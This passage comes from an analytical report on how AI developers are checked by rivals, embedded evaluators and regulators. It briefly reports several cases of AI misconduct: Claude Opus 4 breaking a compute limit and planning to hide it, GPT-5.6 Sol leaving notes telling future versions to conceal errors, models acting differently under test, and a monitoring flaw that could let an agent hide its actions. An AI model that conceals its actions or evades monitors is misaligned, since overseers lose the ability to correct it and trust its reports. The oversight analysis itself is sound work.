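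These mistakes qualify the argument that peers have the best local knowledge. Anthropic's researchers know a great deal about language models in general, but OpenAI's engineers would have spotted the tool problem sooner. A less scrupulous competitor could have published the uncorrected scores, and most readers would not have known they were wrong. Bowman and colleagues say they are uncertain about both the precision of their tests (the share of accusations that are right) and their recall (which corresponds to detection probability). Nobody can calculate either from the exercise, because there was no complete list of the models' real faults to compare the findings with.

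Limited access also affected what each company could find. Anthropic could not test o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's tools did not work with the necessary API. It also could not run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. OpenAI could read at least some of Claude's reasoning, and its report quotes passages in which Opus 4, after breaking a limit on computing resources, planned how to explain this without admitting it. Neither company tested the other's unreleased models, and neither report covers training compute or internal deployment. The exercise evaluated the models' behaviour, so it could not have shown whether either company had lied about how it trained a model.

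Peer evaluation was not especially fast either. By the time the reports came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its own existing research priorities. If so, the exercise mostly confirmed what OpenAI already knew, though a company has reason to say that about a competitor's criticism.

### Attempts to repeat it

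Bowman and colleagues expected close coordination of this kind to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because it takes a lot of organising and requires expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought publishing test materials would scale better. Anthropic has since released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to test other models (*Alignment Science Blog*). A university or government institute can use such a tool without an agreement between competing developers.

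The two companies considered another round. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* reported in September 2026 that they were negotiating a legally binding agreement, under which each would get API access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep data from the tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, also described the talks as continuing. Both relied on The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, which instead placed the deal in the recent past, before that year's cybersecurity incidents. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. His source was a podcast's summary of other reporting, but his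 version fits The Information's headline better than the reports of continuing talks do. None of these accounts describes a second exercise taking place.

The promise not to keep data would have made it harder for each company to copy the other's model. Depending on the wording, it could also have left a tester without the transcripts needed to defend a disputed finding. One solution would be to deposit the transcripts with an auditor both companies trusted.

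Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, proposed a broader scheme that month. According to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, it would include xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies. Each company would give its rivals API access to a model before releasing it. The rivals would run their own tests and warn the public about problems the developer had not fixed. Musk said his competitors had not agreed to this. Testing before release would at least address the delay in the 2025 exercise.

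Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026) explains that Musk expects legal liability to make developers listen to rivals' warnings, because a company that ignored one and then caused harm would be easier to sue or prosecute. Ehsan points out that the same liability gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep it out of the scheme. Letting rivals test its models would give the company a written record of known risks, which it could avoid by staying out. Making the scheme compulsory would remove that advantage, but a state authority would then have to enforce it.

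Public warnings from rivals would also be hard to distinguish from marketing. At the event where he made the proposal, Musk said Anthropic cared more about safety than OpenAI did. He may be right, but he runs a company that competes with OpenAI for customers.

### What developers share through the Frontier Model Forum

Developers cooperate more easily against threats they all face. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information. The agreement covers vulnerabilities such as new jailbreaks, threats such as attempts by malicious groups to misuse a model, and newly discovered capabilities that could endanger the public.

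A member that reports a new jailbreak helps its rivals protect themselves and can expect similar help in return. It has little reason to lie, since the others can try the jailbreak themselves. None of this requires a member to reveal its training compute, admit that it skipped a test or report that another member broke a promise. The Forum therefore serves more to share warnings than to inspect its members, and its agreement is weak evidence that they would expose one another.

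### Accusations of copying

Distillation means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs so that it approximates the stronger model. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid competitors to do this. Accusations of distillation are a good test of how well peer monitoring guards against unwarranted claims, because the accuser usually holds the main evidence in its own usage logs and gains commercially if people believe the accusation.

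In January 2025, shortly after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation, but it did not publish that evidence. In September, when *Nature* published DeepSeek's peer-reviewed paper on R1, the company denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs but acknowledged that its training data included web pages with text generated by OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall, one of the paper's reviewers, told *Nature* that he could not be completely sure DeepSeek had not copied OpenAI, but that other groups' attempts to reproduce the method suggested it could work without copying. Those attempts were a useful independent check on whether DeepSeek needed to copy OpenAI, though they could not establish whether it had.

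OpenAI repeated its accusation in a memo to a US congressional committee in February 2026. Later that month, Anthropic's much more detailed *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity. The accused companies did not immediately answer reporters' questions.

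Anthropic's figures are specific enough for an auditor to check, but the company did not release the logs, and no independent body is known to have examined them. Thousands of false accounts would be good evidence that somebody broke the terms of service. Linking the accounts to a particular company would take further evidence, and showing how much that company's model improved as a result would require access to its training data. A reader could reasonably believe the accusation of fraud while doubting that distillation explains the success of Chinese models.

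American developers have also disagreed over access to each other's models. SQ Magazine reported that Anthropic restricted OpenAI's access to Claude over violations of its terms of service. WIRED reported in August 2025 that Anthropic objected to OpenAI's technical staff using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard industry practice, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

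The dispute matters for monitoring because safety testing and copying can look alike. In both, a competitor sends a model many unusual requests and records the answers. A developer that wants to avoid scrutiny could accuse a tester of copying its model through distillation and close the tester's account. To prevent this, the two developers could register test accounts with a third party in advance and agree on limits to how the accounts are used.

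### Competition law

American competition law restricts agreements between competitors, and AI companies disagree about how far this prevents them from cooperating on safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a narrow antitrust waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

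How much competition law restricts AI developers from monitoring one another probably depends on what they do together. A developer can test a rival's public model and publish the results without agreeing with anyone on prices or output. Competition law is a much bigger obstacle if several developers agree to delay their models or to punish a company that refuses. It therefore limits developers' power to sanction one another more than their ability to detect problems, as it did for the chemical companies in Responsible Care.

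A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence legislation earlier in the year. But Claims Journal rated the chances of any AI proposal passing before the end of 2026 as slim. The bill's list of topics does not include false compute reports or skipped tests. The bill would help American developers compare evidence about Chinese ones, which could make distillation claims more accurate. It could also lead several companies to make the same accusation when they all have a commercial interest in it being accepted.

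Some lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. In October 2026 the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging" (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The companies had asked for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, so the objection applies less to an exchange of test results. Even so, Ehsan warns that two dominant developers could certify each other's models in a way that keeps out competitors without making anyone much safer.

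### What would make a developer report a rival truthfully

A developer needs a reason to report real problems as well as a reason not to invent them. Suppose that publishing a genuine flaw in a rival's model would win a developer $20 million in business. The rival might retaliate by revealing a test that the developer had skipped, which would cost the developer $50 million. The developer gains from publishing only if the chance of retaliation is below 40%. If it instead reports the flaw to an auditor in confidence, the rival may not know whom to blame, but the developer also wins fewer customers. If its gain falls to $5 million, the chance of retaliation must be below 10%. Confidentiality helps only if it reduces the expected loss from retaliation by more than it reduces the reward. With so few developers in the industry, the rival might still guess who reported the flaw.

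The developer would have another reason to report the flaw if it could cause an accident that turned the public against the whole industry. If reporting it would save the developer an expected $15 million by reducing that risk, the confidential report would again be worth $20 million. This incentive led nuclear operators to support INPO.

An auditor could discourage false accusations by requiring evidence that it can reproduce. For a claim about a model's behaviour, the accuser would provide its prompts, settings and transcripts, and the accused would keep the same version of the model available. The auditor would then rerun the test and give the accused a short time to point out errors, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for each other before publication. An accuser whose claims repeatedly failed could lose access to rivals' models. For claims about distillation or training compute, the auditor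 would need logs from both companies, which neither is likely to provide voluntarily.

Some have proposed an industry body, though not one with all these powers. Mint reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has backed an industry-wide safety standards body and a formal process for disclosing serious AI incidents to the government. A standards body could spare testers some of the technical problems of 2025 by agreeing on common tools and methods. It would be a monitor only if somebody also checked whether developers followed the standards.

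The developers might also choose standards that all of them already meet. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the failures, many of which outsiders could have found. They have not tried anything similar with compute records or internal systems, where both have more to lose from disclosure. The need to protect trade secrets is enough to explain this, but they would act the same way if they preferred not to be checked.

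## Independent evaluators inside AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models, but both have let outside evaluators see unreleased models and some internal records. What these evaluators can establish depends on what a company shows them and how long they have to examine it.

### What more access allows

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access for evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term, which the paper tries to do.

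| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | What an evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | Find some dangerous capabilities and weaknesses |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internal values, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | Run more targeted tests |
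| AL3 | White-box: see all the internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | Probably make the most accurate assessment of risk |

Black-box tests are better at proving that a model can do something than that it can't. A model that carries out a cyberattack in a test clearly has that ability, but one that fails may just have been asked in the wrong way. Grey-box access helps evaluators detect rare behaviour because it shows the probabilities behind a model's answers. If a model agrees to a dangerous request once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who collects 100 answers has only about a 10% chance of seeing it agree, but the probabilities could still reveal the risk. With white-box access, an evaluator can retrain the model to stop refusing and then test what it can do.

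Charnock and colleagues expect that giving evaluators more access would reduce both false alarms and missed dangers, because evaluators could repeat tests and understand the results better. The length of an evaluation also matters. Apollo Research, a safety evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the longest evaluations take more than 20 working days.

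Brundage and colleagues grade audits of whole companies instead. Their four AI Assurance Levels depend largely on how much the auditor has to trust what the company says. At the first level, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At the second, auditors see more non-public information and assess the company more broadly. They could rule out that the company had deceived them about something important only at the fourth level. Neither the third nor the fourth level is feasible yet.

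A favourable report today therefore means, at most, that the auditor found no serious problem in what it saw. An evaluator could have full white-box access to a model and still learn little about the company, for example if staff were using a different model internally. The paper's many co-authors include employees of METR, Apollo and the evaluator Transluce, who have an interest in companies buying or accepting deeper audits. But they also admit that auditors can't yet rule out deception, which is unlikely to help sell audits.

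### Claims that only internal records can settle

If an evaluator ran 1,000 tests on a finished model and saw no attempt to undermine safeguards, that would not confirm the claim "Our models have not tried to undermine our safeguards during internal use." The true rate in tests like these would probably be below 0.3%, but if staff had given the model a million tasks, that could still mean up to 3,000 attempts. The model may also behave differently in tests. Research by Apollo and OpenAI found that models sometimes behave differently when they know someone is testing them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

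Even perfect tests would show only what the model does now. Checking the claim about what it did in the past requires logs of internal use, the company's records of suspicious behaviour, and staff who can say whether the logs are complete.

Similarly, a finished model does not show which behaviour was rewarded during training. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised future versions of itself to hide errors from users. Someone who tested only the released model might never have seen these notes. An evaluator with the training transcripts and reward records could look for more notes and check whether training had encouraged them.

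Internal data can also change conclusions about a company's progress. METR investigated Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data on training, compute and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had reported that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before, but METR put the figure at 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. An outsider with only the public models could not have ruled out compute as the cause.

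Evaluators with access to all of a company's training transcripts can still miss rare misbehaviour if they read only a sample. If a model misbehaves in one of every 100,000 transcripts, a team that reads 10,000 chosen at random has about a 10% chance of finding an example. The company's monitoring software can flag transcripts for the team to read, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour it already detects.

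### Reviewing the method

An evaluator can also review a company's tests of its models rather than run its own. METR (2025) did this for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish. Anyone can retrain a model once its weights are public, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could give this one dangerous biological or cyber capabilities. OpenAI's researchers tried to do so themselves, and METR reviewed their experiments.

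OpenAI sent METR a draft paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier model that had gone through the same process. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. One concerned ProtocolQA, a biology test. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the experts on three other biology tests but not yet on this one, so the result could affect whether OpenAI classed a model as highly capable. An early version of the test overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and ran the models again.

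OpenAI counted 9 of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR's own table lists 8 as adopted and one more as partly addressed, which may explain the difference. In the partly addressed recommendation, METR had asked for clear criteria for classing a model's capability as "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical capability in advance, but did not say what they were or how it had chosen them. Without this information, METR could judge whether the experiments were sensible, but not whether OpenAI had changed the thresholds after seeing the results.

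The review was also deliberately narrow. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a comparison between the draft paper and the published one, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. This kind of review takes little effort and can find a bad test before a release depends on it, but it is a much weaker check on whether the company is telling the truth.

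### From the pledge to the contracts

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reported that Faculty's staff would have access "comparable to an employee's", but that the details were not yet settled.

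By mid-October, METR had this access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier make narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The third adds employee-like access, and METR was the only evaluator in it. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was in the first tier, and Anthropic said its other partnerships were at an early stage and had more limited rights. The September description of Faculty's access was therefore premature at best.

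OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe their tasks:

- **Apollo Research** will place six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment will test the monitors.
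- **Transluce** will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of them.

Anthropic's agreement with METR and OpenAI's with Apollo are the easiest to compare. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds some detail on the Anthropic agreement.

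| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four agreed claims, for specific models and periods |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks | OpenAI selects the employees; Apollo can suggest others |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything for reasons of feasibility, security or intellectual property, but not because it is unfavourable |
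| Redactions | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not because it is unfavourable |
| Right to describe limits | METR can publicly dispute a redaction | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. Some such check is reasonable because employees can be wrong. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, and METR considered their answers very weak evidence. But OpenAI's confirmation is a poor test of a criticism of OpenAI. The right to report a refusal helps only if refusals are rare, because readers would learn nothing from any one refusal if OpenAI declined routinely.

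Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes several critics of the agreements, including Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

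The critics are right that this is not employee-like access, because an evaluator can request only the records it knows about, and people often learn about the others through casual conversation. But Apollo will see code, training data, rewards and unreleased versions of models, far more than Anthropic saw when it tested OpenAI's public models in 2025. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but points out that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement signed in late September, without mentioning Altman's earlier and stronger promise. OpenAI could honestly claim to have kept its Accord commitments, but not Altman's promise.

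### Who controls what the evaluators publish

Anthropic's Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI also endorsed editorial independence. But in negotiations, both companies were as of 5 October still seeking strict control over publications, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One of them said Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by 8 October.

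Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text of reports, but that it normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions. The replies don't entirely contradict the sources, because a company with no veto over a report can still have a lot of control if it decides what counts as confidential. One existing contract that Reuters saw could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

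More than 200 researchers signed a letter in which evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff and timely publication.

In its November report on Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was improving its models' capabilities about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. According to Infobae, METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

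Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had "redacted a lot". He said the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He may well be right, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and a reader can't tell which reason justified which deletion. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. A regulator with its own experts could then check whether the redacted evidence supported the published conclusion.

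The report did not come from the embedded team that Anthropic announced in October. McCandlish said the work began well before that programme and was separate from it. METR's publication list up to 5 November has no report labelled as the new team's work. OpenAI signed its agreements only later that month, and Apollo had not said when its four months would begin.

However, earlier pilots have produced results. In March, METR published the findings of a staff member who had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities in the software that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that could have let an agent hide hundreds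 of its actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified this.

The pilot is the best evidence so far that independent evaluators inside a company can find things its own staff have missed. It also shows how little of what they find may reach the public. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. METR and Redwood had no independent right to disclose the redactions, but said they expected more transparency in future.

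### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Korbak was METR's main technical contact during its inquiry into the attack.

In a post quoted by The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR. He said that nobody gave him details or put anything in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied.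 Wang wrote that the dismissals were a signal to the remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It said an investigation had found that all three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their open letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and said it would not argue about the details in public because it generally keeps employment matters private.

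Outsiders can't tell from the public statements which account is right. OpenAI did not say what information the three mishandled, and the three have an obvious interest in their own version. Both accounts could be partly true, since talking to METR may have been Korbak's job and he could still have told it something OpenAI considered off limits. An independent investigator could compare his messages with the policy and with how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar information.

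According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR. OpenAI instead signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later. But Korbak said the terms of the November agreements showed OpenAI quietly retreating from employee-like access.

Whoever is right, the dismissals may make monitoring harder. Embedded evaluators depend on employees to mention strange results or skipped tests, and employees who don't know which conversations could get them fired have good reason to say less. OpenAI's list of approved employees might reassure the people on it, but it does nothing for an unlisted engineer who has seen a problem. A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators, and an outside body to hear disputes about it, would help more.

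### Money, access and loyalty

METR doesn't accept payment from the companies it evaluates. It relies on donations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It could probably pay for the computing credits that developers give it, but only a developer can let it see an unreleased model.

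METR also has a continuing relationship with the companies. From March to early November 2026 it published at least six assessments of Anthropic's models, risk reports or monitoring. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that they give something up for their privileged access. METR and Redwood have acknowledged something similar, saying that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents shaped their judgement calls on the Hugging Face report. They stood by their findings and said that OpenAI's feedback and redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Their acknowledgement is still direct evidence that the need for future access can influence what an unpaid evaluator writes.

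Some other evaluators have closer commercial ties to AI developers. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, and Accenture and Anthropic expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding evaluation capacity. Accenture also plans to evaluate other developers. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. He is right, but saying so does not remove the conflict of interest. Goodfire reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI, which had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The main audience for that work is OpenAI's own researchers, so it would be better to treat Goodfire as a useful supplier than as an auditor.

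Employees who move between evaluators and developers create a similar problem. An evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI may be reluctant to embarrass it. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving in either direction, as well as mandatory disclosure of financial relationships.

Companies worry that evaluators will take their secrets to competitors. Options under discussion in October included having employees watch embedded teams and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. The concern is reasonable. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator with grey-box access may be able to work out details of a model's architecture, and that people who review several companies could pass on knowledge without meaning to. But an evaluator who can work for only one company depends more on that company and can't compare its practices with those of others.

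Some safeguards restrict the evaluator less. During the summer pilot, researchers from METR and Redwood used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels and keeps the most sensitive from most of its own staff. This could let separate METR teams work at Anthropic and OpenAI. But attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

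Shared beliefs could bias evaluators too. An organisation founded out of fear of catastrophic AI risks might be too ready to find danger, or too trusting of a developer whose leaders share that fear. METR's November report gives some evidence against the first bias, since Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected the substantial acceleration it found. The report is less useful for testing whether METR is lenient towards Anthropic. News that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast might alarm regulators, but it could also please investors, and the company was then preparing to sell shares to the public.

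The number of evaluators is a simpler problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that six people can't audit a frontier AI laboratory, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He compared them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks, an analogy Anthropic had used in its own favour. Krell's company sells security services, so he has some interest in more testing, but his point about capacity is hard to dispute. Six people could check a few specific claims thoroughly, but they could not honestly certify that everything else at the company was in order.

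## State authorities and state-licensed auditors

A state can require a company by law to open its records, while an evaluator working under contract sees only what the contract allows. Few governments have passed such laws for advanced AI, and most of their powers date from 2026 or later. The authorities' legal powers are therefore much easier to compare than their results.

### Europe, Britain and Washington

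The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require a developer to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. It can also require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving a misleading answer.

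A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore face a fine of €900 million. If the Commission always imposed the maximum, it would need to detect only about 22% of violations worth €200 million to deter them. California's SB 53, which the Attorney General enforces, caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation. Even certain detection would not deter a developer that stood to gain $200 million, unless it also feared bad publicity or a lawsuit under another law, such as the one California brought against OpenAI in November.

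The Commission has begun with binding requests for information. These produce the developer's own account of, say, its training compute, rather than a measurement. The threat of a fine deters lying only if the Commission has engineers who can recognise a false answer. Under the AI Act, each request must state its legal basis and purpose and specify the information required, so an official can't ask for everything. The EU's Court of Justice can also cancel or reduce a fine.

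The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models largely by agreement with the developers, so developers have a lot of influence over which models they see and for how long. Even so, OpenAI said in September 2025 that the American centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI chose to publicise these examples, so they don't show how often the institutes miss something. Government testing can also cause problems, as when some British test runs reached outside systems in 2026.

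None of these authorities can hire freely, because specialised evaluators are so scarce.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary and gives the state no new powers. Six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it. A signatory that quietly dropped its auditor would risk embarrassment and perhaps the President's anger, which may be a considerable deterrent but is unpredictable. The accord also doesn't apply to companies that decline to sign it.

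### Regulatory markets

Governments that lack experts could license private ones. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, has developed this idea as "regulatory markets", the arrangement that Bova and colleagues modelled. The state sets a required result, such as a maximum acceptable risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. It licenses private organisations to work out how to test for that result, and every developer must pay one of them for oversight. The organisations compete to find better or cheaper methods, and the state withdraws the licence of any that lets dangerous models through.

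AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises the case for licensing private verifiers. Legislators and agencies understand AI less well than the companies building it, and rules fixed in advance go out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology and can change their tests without waiting for a new law. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued for a version he calls "private governance", which he likens to bank supervision. The non-profit Fathom turned that version into model legislation.

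Fathom sponsored SB 813 in California, but the bill changed a great deal on its way to becoming law. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), the March 2025 version would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a state-designated private body had certified. A developer would therefore have gained a great deal from claiming compliance it hadn't earned, and the people its model harmed would have borne the losses. A later draft replaced the immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut.

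By July 2026 the bill centred instead on a state commission, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The commission would have written two standards for AI systems, one for minimum compliance with the law and a more demanding one for safety. Legislators removed the commission and both standards on 24 August. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed the change but still called a separate Californian framework for auditors premature.

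California's governor signed what remained of SB 813 on 9 September. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for independent verification organisations and procedures for suspending them. Grounds for suspension include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. An organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, provided that the payment does not depend on the result. It may still favour the company in the hope of being hired again. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive.

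SB 813 does not require developers to hire such an organisation, and the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes it as a voluntary framework. Hadfield's design requires the state to choose a result and developers to buy oversight. SB 813 includes neither requirement, so it is closer to a quality mark for auditors than to a regulatory market.

The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This makes good use of rivals' knowledge, because the engineers can explain which tests are easy to cheat on without having to accuse anyone of cheating.

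A companion law, AB 1405, governs auditors who check whether AI developers' internal controls comply with state law. From January 2029, these auditors must be on a public register before selling such audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. An earlier, stricter draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The official digest of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor could apply as soon as the audit ends.

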